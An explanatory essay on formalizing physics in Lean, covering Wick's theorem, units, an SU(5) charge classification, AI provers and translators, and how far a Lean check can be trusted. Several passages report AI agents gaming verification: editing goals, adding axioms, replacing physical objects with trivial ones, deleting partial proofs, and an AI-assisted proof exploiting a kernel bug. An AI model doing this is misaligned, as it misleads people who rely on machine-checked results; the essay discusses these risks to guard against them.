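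On paper, physicists mark a pair by drawing a bracket between two operators. In *Digitalizing Wick's theorem*, Tooby-Smith (2025) replaced the drawing with a set of pairs of positions. For a list of six operators numbered 0 to 5, the set {{0, 2}, {1, 4}} represents two brackets and leaves operators 3 and 5 unpaired. This definition depends only on the length of the list, so Lean can compute all possible pairings.

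Much of the proof dealt with signs. Swapping two fermions, such as electrons or quarks, multiplies a product by −1. Tooby-Smith defined the sign of a pairing by moving the partners next to each other, starting from the left. If all six operators in the example are fermions, operator 2 has to pass operator 1, and operator 4 has to pass operator 3. The two factors of −1 cancel, so the sign is +1. A physicist would take for granted that the order of moves doesn't affect the sign, but proving it in Lean required lemmas. It holds only if bosons pair with bosons and fermions with fermions.

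The theorem also needed somewhere to live. Textbooks state it for operators on the space of states of a quantum field theory, which is hard to construct. Tooby-Smith instead built an algebra from symbols for creation and annihilation parts and imposed only the rules that the proof uses. The rules concern commutators, the differences between products in the two possible orders (for two fermions, the sum takes the place of the difference):

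- Two creation parts have commutator zero.
- Two annihilation parts have commutator zero.
- A boson and a fermion have commutator zero.
- The commutator of any two parts itself has commutator zero with every other part.

Wick's theorem then holds in any theory whose operators obey these rules, however a physicist constructs them. This choice avoids having to define a quantum field theory, a problem on which Woit and Douglas's group disagreed, but only because Wick's theorem is a statement about algebra.

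The proof works by induction on the number of operators. It moves the latest operator to the front and applies the theorem to the rest. In each resulting term, the latest operator either stays unpaired or pairs with one of the unpaired operators, and these choices produce every pairing of the full list exactly once. Tooby-Smith also proved a version for ordinary products and one for products that are already in normal order before the time ordering, where operators at equal times must not pair. The development took 52 files, with 193 definitions and 929 lemmas. As far as he knew, nobody had formalized the theorem in any proof assistant before.

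A more recent Lean proof takes a shorter route to a related result. *Algebraic Completeness of Feynman Premeasures* (2026) starts from a single function that contains all the averages of a free field,

Z(j) = exp(−(i/2) j·A⁻¹j)

where A is a symmetric matrix and j is a list of variables, one for each component of the field. Differentiating with respect to some of these variables and then setting j to zero gives the average of the corresponding product, up to constant factors. The first derivative brings down a factor of −i(A⁻¹j), which vanishes at j = 0 unless a later derivative acts on it. Each derivative must therefore find a partner, and the product rule generates all the pairings. Here the components are ordinary commuting variables, so the proof has no operators to put in order and no fermion signs to track. A physicist who needs either would still want the longer version.

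### Units and dimensions

In Lean, a length of 3 metres and a time of 3 seconds are both the number 3 unless an author adds something to tell them apart. Physicists routinely use the difference to catch many algebra mistakes, because an equation that sets a length equal to a time must be wrong.

The most direct solution is to put the dimension into the type, so that Lean rejects the sum of a length and a time as soon as someone writes it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote a version of this approach in July 2025, and contributors discussed it in the forum thread *physical units* (Walck, Tooby-Smith and colleagues, 2025). However, Lean treats two types as the same only if it can verify by calculation that they agree. Momentum and mass times speed passed this test as long as the exponents were whole numbers. But engineers measure electrical noise in volts per square root of a hertz, which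 requires fractional exponents, and Lean did not simplify sums of fractions automatically. Eric Wieser, another participant, supplied a command that makes Lean do this.

*Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) makes the dimension part of the data instead. It defines a dimension as a function that assigns an exponent to each base dimension. The dimension of velocity, for example, assigns 1 to length, −1 to time and 0 to mass. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents. The paper proves that dimensions form an Abelian group under this operation, so the order of multiplication doesn't matter and every dimension has an inverse. Users can choose the base dimensions, and the code includes one for currency.

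They had first tried putting dimensions into types, but found that even v = x/t required a conversion between "length over time" and "velocity". One drawback of their solution is that Lean now accepts an expression that adds a velocity to a time, and the mistake appears only when someone tries to prove that the dimensions match. Another drawback, which Wieser pointed out, is that a + b and b + a need not be equal under their definition of addition.

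The framework still works for real theorems. Bobbin and colleagues used it for the Buckingham Pi theorem, which gives the number of independent dimensionless combinations that can be formed from a set of quantities. They also applied it to the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two molecules, and proved at what separation the energy is zero and what force follows from the potential.

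Tooby-Smith wanted Physlib to keep track of dimensions and also capture what they mean. In his definition, a quantity with a dimension is a function that takes a choice of units and returns a value. A certain length might return 2 for metres and 200 for centimetres. It has the dimension of length because its value scales this way whenever the units change. An equation is dimensionally correct if its truth doesn't depend on the choice of units. E = mc² meets this condition because going from metres to centimetres multiplies both sides by 10,000.

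This approach makes dimensional correctness a theorem that later proofs can use, for instance to switch to more convenient units halfway through an argument. It also handles vectors, which Tao's version did not do directly. But the code was harder to use. In August 2025 Tooby-Smith stated in Lean that a force that accelerates 2 kilograms at 3 metres per second squared is 6 newtons, but he left `sorry` in place of the proof.

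Contributors to the same thread disagreed about how to define the metre. Physlib had introduced it as an axiom, and a newcomer, Izan Beltran, asked why it wasn't just the number 1. Tooby-Smith replied that nothing in mathematics singles out one unit of length, and that people picked the metre with a reference stick. He liked that `#print axioms` would list the metre, because the list then recorded which things from the real world a result depended on. Wieser preferred a declaration that hides the metre's value without adding an axiom, since nobody would then have to ask whether the axiom was safe. Tooby-Smith conceded that this outweighed the advantage of having the metre listed. Douglas similarly kept his physical postulates out of Lean's axioms.

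Others have since worked on conversion between units. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) describes several rounds of review, each of which found that the text claimed more than the Lean proofs established and led to stronger proofs.

### A million models reduced to 102

Physlib can also help with questions that physicists usually give to a search program. *Physics as Code* (Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith, 2026) takes an example from grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as parts of a single force. The simplest such theory has a symmetry called SU(5). Its quarks and leptons come in two types of field, **10** and **5̄**, named after their numbers of components. The versions in the study also have two Higgs fields, H_u and H_d.

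Some models inspired by string theory add another symmetry, which gives every field a charge. A term can appear in the theory only if the charges of its fields add up to zero, so the charges determine which processes can happen. Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith wanted every choice of charges that meets four requirements:

- The theory contains the term that gives the top quark its mass.
- It contains none of eight dangerous terms, some of which would let protons decay.
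- No dangerous term of a certain class comes back when physicists repair a missing mass term.
- Both Higgs fields and both types of matter are present.

One of their examples gives H_u the charge −2, H_d the charge −3, **5̄** the charge 0 and **10** the charge −1. The top-quark term combines two **10** fields with H_u, which enters with its sign reversed, so the total charge is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 and the theory allows the term. None of the eight dangerous terms has a total charge of zero, so the theory excludes them. It also excludes the mass term for the bottom quark, which has a total charge of −4. Physicists can restore that term by adding a field of charge 4. The added field would also bring back any dangerous term with a total of −4, but this example has none.

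Suppose the charges can be any whole number from −3 to 3. Each Higgs field is either absent or has one of seven charges, which makes eight options. Each type of matter can have any subset of the seven charges, since different particles of one type may have different charges, and that makes 128 options. The number of candidates is

8 × 8 × 128 × 128 = 1,048,576

and exactly 102 of them meet all four requirements.

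The proof that no others exist starts from the smallest sets of charges that allow the top-quark term. Such a set contains one charge for H_u and either one or two charges for **10**. With seven charges available, there are only 20 such sets. Each can be completed in 49 ways by adding one charge for H_d and one for **5̄**, so there are 980 complete starting sets. A program discards those that break a prohibition and adds further matter charges to the rest, one at a time, until it finds nothing new.

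This procedure can't miss an acceptable set, because adding a charge never removes a term that was already allowed. If a set of charges allows no dangerous terms, neither does any of its subsets. Any acceptable set therefore contains one of the 980 starting sets, and one can build it up from there without passing through a forbidden set.

Lean checks the result, so the search program itself doesn't have to be correct. The library includes the program's list of 102 sets as a definition. Lean checks that every set on the list meets the requirements, that the list includes all the acceptable starting sets, and that adding one charge to a listed set gives either another listed set or a forbidden one. Each set has at most 14 charges to add, so the last check covers about 1,400 cases. Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith proved a general theorem that any list with these properties is complete, so passing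 the checks proves that this list is complete.

An ordinary scan could also have found the 102 sets, since a computer can easily check a million cases. But a reader would have to trust that the program generated every case and didn't discard any by mistake. Scans also quickly become impractical as the number of charges grows. With fifteen charges instead of seven, there would be about 275 billion candidates. The general theorem would still apply, but someone would have to compute and check a new list.

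Lean guarantees the result only for the definitions as written. Physlib stores the charge of H_u with the opposite sign from the one it has in the top-quark term, so the definition of that term needs a minus sign. Without it, Lean could have certified a complete list of the wrong sets. The study also leaves out later requirements, such as anomaly cancellation and the absence of unobserved particles, so the 102 sets are candidates rather than finished models. Adding requirements can only shorten the list, so the other 1,048,474 sets stay excluded unless a physicist changes one of the original four requirements.

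Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith put their definitions into Physlib so that others could add those requirements. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) instead provides its Lean proof, which builds on Mathlib, as a supplementary file. The paper rules out certain symmetries in grand unified theories and applies its main theorem to SU(5). Its main results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof is as secure as one in Physlib. But a physicist who wanted to combine it with the list of 102 would probably first have to show that the two sets of definitions describe the same theory.

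## AI systems that write physics in Lean

Tooby-Smith wrote his Higgs formalization largely by himself, but AI systems write most of the code in many newer physics projects. The work involves translation, which turns a physicist's text into a formal statement along with any definitions it needs, and proving, which supplies a proof for a statement already in Lean. Krippendorf and colleagues, writing in October 2026, consider AI systems very good at proving and less reliable at translation, and they attribute the difference to feedback. Lean quickly checks whether a proposed proof works, so an AI system can keep trying, but Lean can't check whether a statement means what the physicist meant.

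### From a textbook problem to a checked proof

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for AI systems that has a problem like the following. An object moves along a line, and its position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres. The AI system must show that the object's initial velocity is −2 metres per second and that its acceleration is a constant 6 metres per second squared.

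An autoformalization pipeline converts such a text into checked Lean code in stages. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes one for physics problems. An AI model first writes a blueprint that separates the physical laws, the given values, any results from earlier parts of the problem, and the claim. In the example, the laws are that velocity is the rate of change of position and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. The position formula is given, and the two numbers are the claim.

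An AI agent then searches Mathlib and PhysLean (now Physlib) for definitions it can use. Here it would find `deriv`, Mathlib's derivative. If the libraries have nothing suitable, the agent writes a small definition of its own. It then drafts the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```
theorem motion (x : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ∀ t, x t = 3 * t ^ 2 - 2 * t) :
    deriv x 0 = -2 ∧ ∀ t, deriv (deriv x) t = 6 := by
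  sorry
```

Lean tries to compile the draft. If the agent had written `velocity x 0` without defining `velocity`, Lean would report an unknown name, and the agent would use the message to revise the draft. The agent repeats this until the statement compiles.

A statement that compiles can still be wrong, so a physics reviewer compares it with the original problem. The reviewer rejects statements that leave out a law or a value given in a figure, are trivially true, or assume the answer. The pipeline then freezes the statement, because an AI system might otherwise edit its goal to make it easier. A prover then replaces `sorry` with a proof, using Lean's error messages in the same way. The proof for the example needs little more than the rules for differentiating a polynomial.

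Pipelines differ in when they review the formal statement. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) does it after the proof. Once the code compiles, an AI model assesses whether it matches the problem, and a physicist accepts the result or sends it back for another round of revision. Reviewing the statement first saves the work of proving the wrong theorem, but reviewing it last lets the physicist see the proof too, and a suspiciously short proof may mean the statement is wrong.

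### Proving a given statement

AI models scored low on the first tests of proving physics statements in Lean. Li and colleagues wrote 200 formal statements based on university textbooks and competition problems, and gave each model 16 attempts to prove each one. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 39.5% of the statements.

Gemini reached that score only with access to a library of units and physical laws that Li and colleagues had written for the test. (They call it PhysLib, but it is not the Physlib described above.) Without the library, Gemini scored 7.5%. The library added 11.75 percentage points on average, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 each gained about 32 points, while the five small open models gained between 3 and 4.5. The larger models were evidently much better at using definitions they had not seen before.

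Such a test can contain less physics than its subject suggests. In Li and colleagues' version of the moving object, the formula for motion at constant acceleration, x = ½at² + v₀t, is one of the hypotheses, so the prover only has to compare two polynomials and read off the coefficients, without differentiating anything.

In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a small model by training it on physics. They took 3,183 lemmas from PhysLean and set aside 250 at random for testing. To get more training material, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten conjectures based on each of the remaining lemmas. About a quarter of these compiled, and three small provers proved 2,608 of those, which brought the training set to 5,541 examples. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. It wrote proofs, Lean checked them, and the reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 for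 a failure.

The model's score on the test rose from 34.0% to 36.4%, a gain of six lemmas out of 250. That is too few to rule out luck, since the models generate their attempts partly at random. The training and test lemmas also came from the same library, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles physics that PhysLean doesn't cover.

The trained model nevertheless did better than GPT-5 (26.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34.4%). Zhang and colleagues saw this as promising for small specialist models. But their test counted separate attempts and did not let a model revise a proof in response to errors Lean reported. By October 2026, Krippendorf and colleagues found that the newest general-purpose models and agent systems tend to outperform specialist models that write a proof in one go.

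A July 2026 test did use agents, giving four models 76 theorems to prove (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*). Scores were out of 100, with harder theorems counting for more. GPT-5.5 did best, with 60.4 on quantum algorithms and 59.6 on quantum information. All four models scored higher on both subjects when they could consult a library written for the field. The largest gain was 15.9 points, for GPT-5.5 in quantum information. Each score comes from a single run, and the runs with and without the library also differed in other ways, so the library may not explain the whole gain. The scores also depend on how well the theorems were stated, and *AxQM* identifies two of the 76 as trivial in the form given to the models. One of these lets a constant vary from case to case when it should be the same for all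 of them, much as in the 2006 Higgs theorem.

Models have improved since then. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, an October 2026 study of software verification, GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the theorems in a benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. Each model had up to three hours and ten rounds per theorem. These theorems concern computer programs, but the task is the same as in physics, since the model has to prove a statement it is given in Lean. The low physics scores from 2025 are therefore poor evidence that proving physics statements is still hard.

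AxQM would be a good test of the newer models. It has 1,019 tasks, about four times as many as any earlier physics benchmark of this kind. Its creators have a proof of every statement but keep the proofs private. The shortest tasks are one-line identities, while the longest known proof needs more than 450 additional definitions and lemmas. The benchmark came out in September 2026 without scores for any model.

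### Translating the physics

To test translation directly, Meadows and colleagues built FormalPhysics, a set of 200 university problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, with written solutions and complete Lean proofs. One physicist produced it in a month with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for about $50. They then had several models write the formal statements without human help. Lean checked whether each statement compiled, and another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether it preserved the logic of the original.

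| System | Compiles | Preserves the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-7B, one attempt | 51.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 14.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.1, after seeing Lean's errors | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, working as an agent | 31% | 72.5% |
| Physicist with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 72% |

Kimina, a small model trained to write Lean statements, produced code that often compiled but rarely matched the problem. GPT-5.1's drafts matched the problem more often, but most didn't compile. The pipeline revised the physicist's set until all of it compiled, so its 100% isn't comparable with the other scores. Surprisingly, the judge rated this set slightly lower than GPT-5.1's drafts. Meadows and colleagues explain that Lean doesn't directly support the vector calculus and quantum notation in many of the problems, so the code had to use something else to compile.

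The judge's percentages are rough. A second AI judge also ranked GPT-5.1 first, but found that only 28% of the model's first attempts preserved the logic.

Meadows and colleagues also examined what the finished proofs establish. In more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics problems, the code replaces a physical object with a simpler one. In one case, a quantum state, which should be a vector in a space with an inner product, becomes a single complex number z, so Lean verifies little more than that z times its complex conjugate equals |z|². In a problem about electric potential, the code omits the integral, and the theorem reduces to x − 0 = x. In about a quarter of the problems, the Lean version improves on the written solution by including an assumption missing from it, such as the requirement that a denominator not be zero.

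Mathematics has similar problems, but they are worse in physics. A mathematics paper usually labels its definitions and theorems. As Krippendorf and colleagues point out, physics papers often mix definitions, assumptions, calculations and interpretation, so the hardest part can be working out what to formalize.

Even a precise sentence can contain many assumptions. Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers on a quantum computer, repeatedly multiplies by a number x and keeps the remainder after division by N. A textbook might say "let r be the order of x modulo N", meaning that r is the smallest positive exponent for which x^r leaves remainder 1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' theorem about this step has six explicit hypotheses, including that x is positive, that it is less than N and that the two numbers have no common factor. Another is that x has an inverse modulo N, which follows from the lack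 of a common factor but has to be given separately for Mathlib's definition of order.

Translation has also improved since the 2025 models that FormalPhysics tested. The AI system that Koppens described went through nearly all the formalizable items in a standard quantum computing textbook. Krippendorf and colleagues say that people who use models for definitions are steadily coming to trust them, though the models still make embarrassing mistakes.

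### Coding assistants in the free-field project

Douglas and colleagues combined the two tasks in a long project to construct a free quantum field. Two of the four authors began in July 2025 with an informal outline, which they gave to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to translate into Lean. The code was poor, but it suggested definitions and theorems they would need. They then wrote the basic definitions and the five axioms by hand.

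Coding assistants wrote most of what followed. At first the group used GPT and Gemini models through GitHub Copilot, with a tool that shows the model Lean's errors and remaining goals. They describe the arrival of Claude Code in autumn 2025 as the biggest single improvement. By the end, in early 2026, they mainly used Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

The group built much of the proof backwards from the results they wanted. When an AI assistant got stuck, they asked it to propose a simpler "helper lemma" that would be enough to finish the proof. They added the lemma to the code as a temporary axiom and listed it to prove later. They preferred an axiom to a `sorry` because the assistant then kept working on the original problem instead of turning to the gap.

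Helper lemmas could be false, so the assistants tested some of them on numerical examples. The main safeguard was to show a lemma proposed by one model to the others. Claude was usually best at writing code, while Gemini had a better grasp of the mathematics and physics. Later the group asked for lemmas general enough to appear in a textbook, without any of the project's own definitions. For instance, an assistant might state a lemma for a space of any dimension rather than for the project's four-dimensional spacetime. These lemmas were less often false and also easier to prove.

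Several things went wrong along the way:

- Early assistants tended to abandon difficult proofs and delete their partial work. The group had to tell them not to remove a large block of code unless they could name the obstacle.
- Sometimes an assistant worked for hours and added lemma after lemma without getting closer to a proof. Once a person suggested a better route, it could usually carry it out quickly.
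- The assistants relied heavily on comments in the code, including outdated ones. Their summaries dwelt on bookkeeping and left out the main mathematical ideas.
- They applied familiar results where those results did not hold. For example, an assistant might treat matrices whose entries anticommute as if they were ordinary complex matrices.

Mistakes in definitions were the hardest to notice. Several definitions were wrong, including the group's own first versions of the axioms and the integral that Nissim questioned. Asking a model to translate the Lean code back into English did not reliably reveal such errors. It worked better to use each new definition right away to prove another fact that should be true. One such test usually exposed a hidden mistake.

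People therefore worked mostly on the definitions, the overall plan and which theorems to assume. Proving became less of a bottleneck during the project. In February 2026 Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, a standard result about probability distributions, in two days and almost without help. By March the group was also letting agents draft definitions under close human review, with reasonable success. It still thought writing them by hand was arguably best for anyone with enough time and expertise.

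### Where agents have worked since April 2026

Most of the recent physics that AI agents have formalized is quantum information. AxQM lists several examples from July 2026. In one, a team of agents formalized a theorem about matrix-product states, a compact way to describe long chains of quantum particles. In another, agents formalized Shor's algorithm and its use against two common kinds of encryption. A third project used agents to design quantum neural networks with verified properties. AxQM also lists a machine-checked proof from June that settled an open conjecture in quantum optimization.

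This concentration arises because much of quantum information uses finite-dimensional linear algebra, which Mathlib covers well. *MerLean* (2026), which describes an earlier system, makes this point about its own results. The system turned three research papers on quantum computation into more than 41,000 lines of Lean without human intervention. It also translates its code back into ordinary language so that physicists who don't know Lean can review it. Douglas and colleagues' experience suggests that reviewers should not rely on that translation alone.

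Douglas published a Seiberg–Witten formalization in July, a rare recent example from outside this area. It relies on classical theorems that Mathlib lacks.

### When the library lacks a definition

A gap in a library causes different problems depending on whether a theorem or a definition is missing. If a theorem is missing, a prover can often find another route. One exercise in the textbook behind AxQM asks for a proof that every quantum channel leaves some state unchanged. (A channel describes how a quantum system can change, including through noise.) The book suggests using Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which Mathlib doesn't have. The proof behind the benchmark uses an average instead. Start with any state ρ, apply the channel Φ again and again, and average the first n states:

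ρ̄ₙ = (ρ + Φ(ρ) + … + Φⁿ⁻¹(ρ))/n

Applying Φ to the average of ρ, Φ(ρ), …, Φⁿ⁻¹(ρ) changes it by (Φⁿ(ρ) − ρ)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Because the set of states is compact, a subsequence of these averages converges, and Φ leaves its limit unchanged. This is a different proof of the same statement.

A statement can't be written in Lean if a definition it needs is missing. AxQM ran into this problem with systems of several quantum registers. The inner product of two states needs complex conjugates on one side, but Mathlib's functions of several variables had no way to include them. The team had to change 24 files in its own copy of Mathlib, and the change was still waiting for review in September 2026.

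An AI agent in this position can take an easier route by defining a special case, adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, or using a simpler object, such as the complex number that replaced the quantum state in FormalPhysics. The result still compiles, and the later proof may be shorter. Telling an agent to keep the physical meaning, as the pipeline in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* does, helps only if a reviewer can recognise when the agent hasn't done so.

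Theorems from projects with different definitions are hard to combine, so a definition that works well in one project can still cause trouble later. Krippendorf and colleagues report that AI systems also prove lemmas that are already in a library. Better search tools would help, but they could miss a lemma that has a different name or mathematical form. Krippendorf and colleagues expect formalization to take less work as libraries grow, because a physics derivation consists mostly of standard results, and AI systems can reliably fill the small gaps that remain.

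### A library for the Electron-Ion Collider

Some physicists want to write the definitions before AI agents need them. At a meeting in Glasgow in July 2026, Wouter Deconinck of the University of Manitoba presented such a project for the Electron-Ion Collider, an accelerator planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory. His talk, Deconinck (2026), *Digitalizing DIS in Lean 4*, concerns deep inelastic scattering (DIS), in which physicists fire electrons at protons hard enough to break them apart. Physicists use the scattered electrons to work out how quarks and gluons share the proton's momentum. Deconinck's group is extending Physlib's work with definitions for these collisions and for how they relate to what detectors measure.

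Some of this suits Lean well. Physicists describe each collision by two numbers, Q² and x. Q² measures how hard the electron strikes, and x is defined by

x = Q²/(2P·q)

where P is the proton's energy and momentum and q is the energy and momentum that the electron transfers. If M is the proton's mass and W is the combined mass of everything the proton turns into, a few lines of algebra give

W² = M² + Q²(1/x − 1)

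W can't be smaller than M, because the proton is the lightest baryon and at least one baryon must remain after such a collision. So x can't be greater than 1. Lean could check this argument, but would require the fact about the proton as an explicit premise. An AI agent that reported a collision with x = 1.2 would then contradict a theorem.

Other parts depend more on experiment. Parton distribution functions describe how many quarks and gluons carry each fraction of the proton's momentum, and physicists obtain them mainly by fitting data. A Lean definition could require the fractions to add up to the whole momentum, so an agent would have to prove this for any functions it proposed. But many functions meet that condition, and physicists need measurements to tell which are right.

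Deconinck describes the planned library as an "un-hallucinable" guardrail for AI agents, which overstates what it could do. Douglas argues that the typical error in AI-written physics is a false premise presented as a derived result, rather than a mistake in algebra. The library would not stop an agent from adding such a premise as a hypothesis, so a physicist would still have to notice it was wrong.

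## What a successful Lean check leaves open

The false Higgs theorem of 2006 would have passed a Lean check if one quantifier had been in the wrong place. Suppose an AI translator reads that a potential must be bounded from below in all directions, and writes a definition that gives each direction its own bound. The table compares this definition with the faithful one. V is the potential, H is a pair of doublets, and `t • H` is H with both doublets multiplied by a real number t, so varying t traces a straight line through zero field.

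| | Faithful definition | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | `∃ c, ∀ H, ∀ t, c ≤ V (t • H)` | `∀ H, ∃ c, ∀ t, c ≤ V (t • H)` |
| Meaning | One constant lies beneath all values of V. | Each line through zero field has its own constant. |
| Verdict on V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴ | Unstable | Stable |
| Equivalent to condition C? | No | Yes |

With the mistranslation, the 2006 claim is easy to prove, because condition C is an exact test of whether V has a lower limit along each line. The statement in Lean would be:

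```
theorem stable_iff_conditionC (P : PotentialParameters) :
    PotentialIsStable P ↔ ConditionC P
```

Lean would accept the proof without a `sorry` or any unusual axiom. The mistake is in the definition of `PotentialIsStable`, so someone who read only these two lines would conclude that Maniatis and colleagues were right.

A good way to test the definition is to try to derive, from `PotentialIsStable P`, a single constant that bounds V from below for every H. This takes one step with the faithful definition, setting t = 1, and is impossible with the mistranslation. Trying the definition on familiar potentials would probably not expose the mistake, because the two versions disagree only about some marginal potentials.

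A physicist could easily make this mistake. Tooby-Smith closes his paper by warning that checking a potential only along rays, the straight lines out from zero field, does not always show whether it is stable.

### What a reader has to trust

A paper that says "checked in Lean" asks its readers to trust five things:

| Layer | How it could fail in the Higgs case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets a faulty proof through. | Run other kernels. |
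| Axioms | An added axiom gives all directions a common bound. | Use `#print axioms`. |
| Definitions | "Stable" has its quantifiers in the wrong order. | Read them, and prove test lemmas. |
| Theorem statement | An extra hypothesis excludes the marginal case. | Read it. |
| Match with the prose | The paper claims more than the code proves. | Compare the two. |

Software can do most of the checking of the kernel and the axioms. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal proofs to oversee AI, describes this as the main benefit of Lean, because people then only have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant.

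That can still be a lot of work. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on Xena for anyone judging a Lean project, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

An expert can usually answer the first question quickly if Mathlib has the necessary definitions. If it doesn't, the statement can depend on thousands of lines of new code. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom used an AI system to formalize it, and the meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the successful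 proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

This reasoning works for the classification because a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false. If one group were defined wrongly, the true group would be missing from the list and the proof would fail. In the Higgs example, the mistake makes a false theorem true, so a successful proof is no evidence that the definition is right. Sometimes the mismatch is more obvious. Buzzard counts about 38 papers in OpenAI's October release whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem.

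Compiling the code is routine for a small project. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because an AI system might change a definition or add an assumption to make its task easier. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, suggests that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns of inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem, though he thought such tricks had been rare up to then.

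A program called Comparator can check that an AI system has proved the statement it was given. Someone writes the statement in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and Comparator compares this file with the solution the AI system submits. According to Lean's documentation, the guarantee depends on a working sandbox and a correct kernel; if the user also runs an independent kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

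The challenge can also leave definitions blank. In de Moura's example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the solver must supply a number called `large` and prove that it is greater than 37. The sample solution uses 38. If a physicist left the definition of `PotentialIsStable` blank, the solver could likewise choose it, and the mistranslation would be an acceptable answer. The physicist therefore has to write that definition into the challenge.

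Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by AI. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now used a standard axiom that, according to the site, they avoided. The biggest problem was the site's text, which went beyond what the files proved in 13 statements. The review left another 20 discrepancies for later. In most of these, the file proves a fact about its own definition, while the page describes the real object the definition is meant to represent. The collection is small and AI agents did the comparison, but it shows that code can pass every kernel without supporting the claims made for it.

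### The kernel bug of July 2026

Buzzard's fourth question had recently become more pressing. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a bug in the kernel.

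*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that some complicated type definitions have parameters that appear nowhere in the data they describe. When the kernel simplified such a definition, it dropped those parameters before checking them. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression in such a parameter and use it to prove a falsehood, but only by writing a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks definitions before they reach the kernel.

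On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the week-old version he used accepted the false proof because of a different one, which its developer had since fixed.

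Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was not persuaded by this defence. He compared storing whole proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

Two days later de Moura had a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones he found. A second kernel can therefore catch real bugs, but since Selsam was searching for them, his results don't show that one has ever kept anyone from believing a false theorem.

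By October Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that checks a project with all four and the official kernel. One of the four, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a matching structure in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

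A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program remains a risk. Another kernel, con-ron, is a Rust translation of con-leche and uses a different compiler, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

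Even a kernel without bugs would be useless if Lean's underlying logic were inconsistent, a concern Hales addresses in his October 2026 discussion of Lean's reliability. Lean uses a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced after finding a paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. In type theory, writing down such a set is a syntax error. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by B. Werner on Lean's family of type theories. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into one of these type theories, and that type theory back into set theory, provided the set theory also includes certain very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore produce a contradiction in that set theory. Con-leche's proof uses a similar argument for a particular program.

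Given these results, kernel errors are a small part of the risk for a physics paper. All five kernels would accept the mistranslated Higgs theorem because its proof is valid.

### Is faithful translation possible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that better software can't fully solve the problem of translation. They distinguish between finding a formal proof and translating a text. To find a formal proof, an AI system starts with a correct Lean statement and uses the written proof as a guide. Success proves the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the system may have taken a different route. A system that translates a text must also preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

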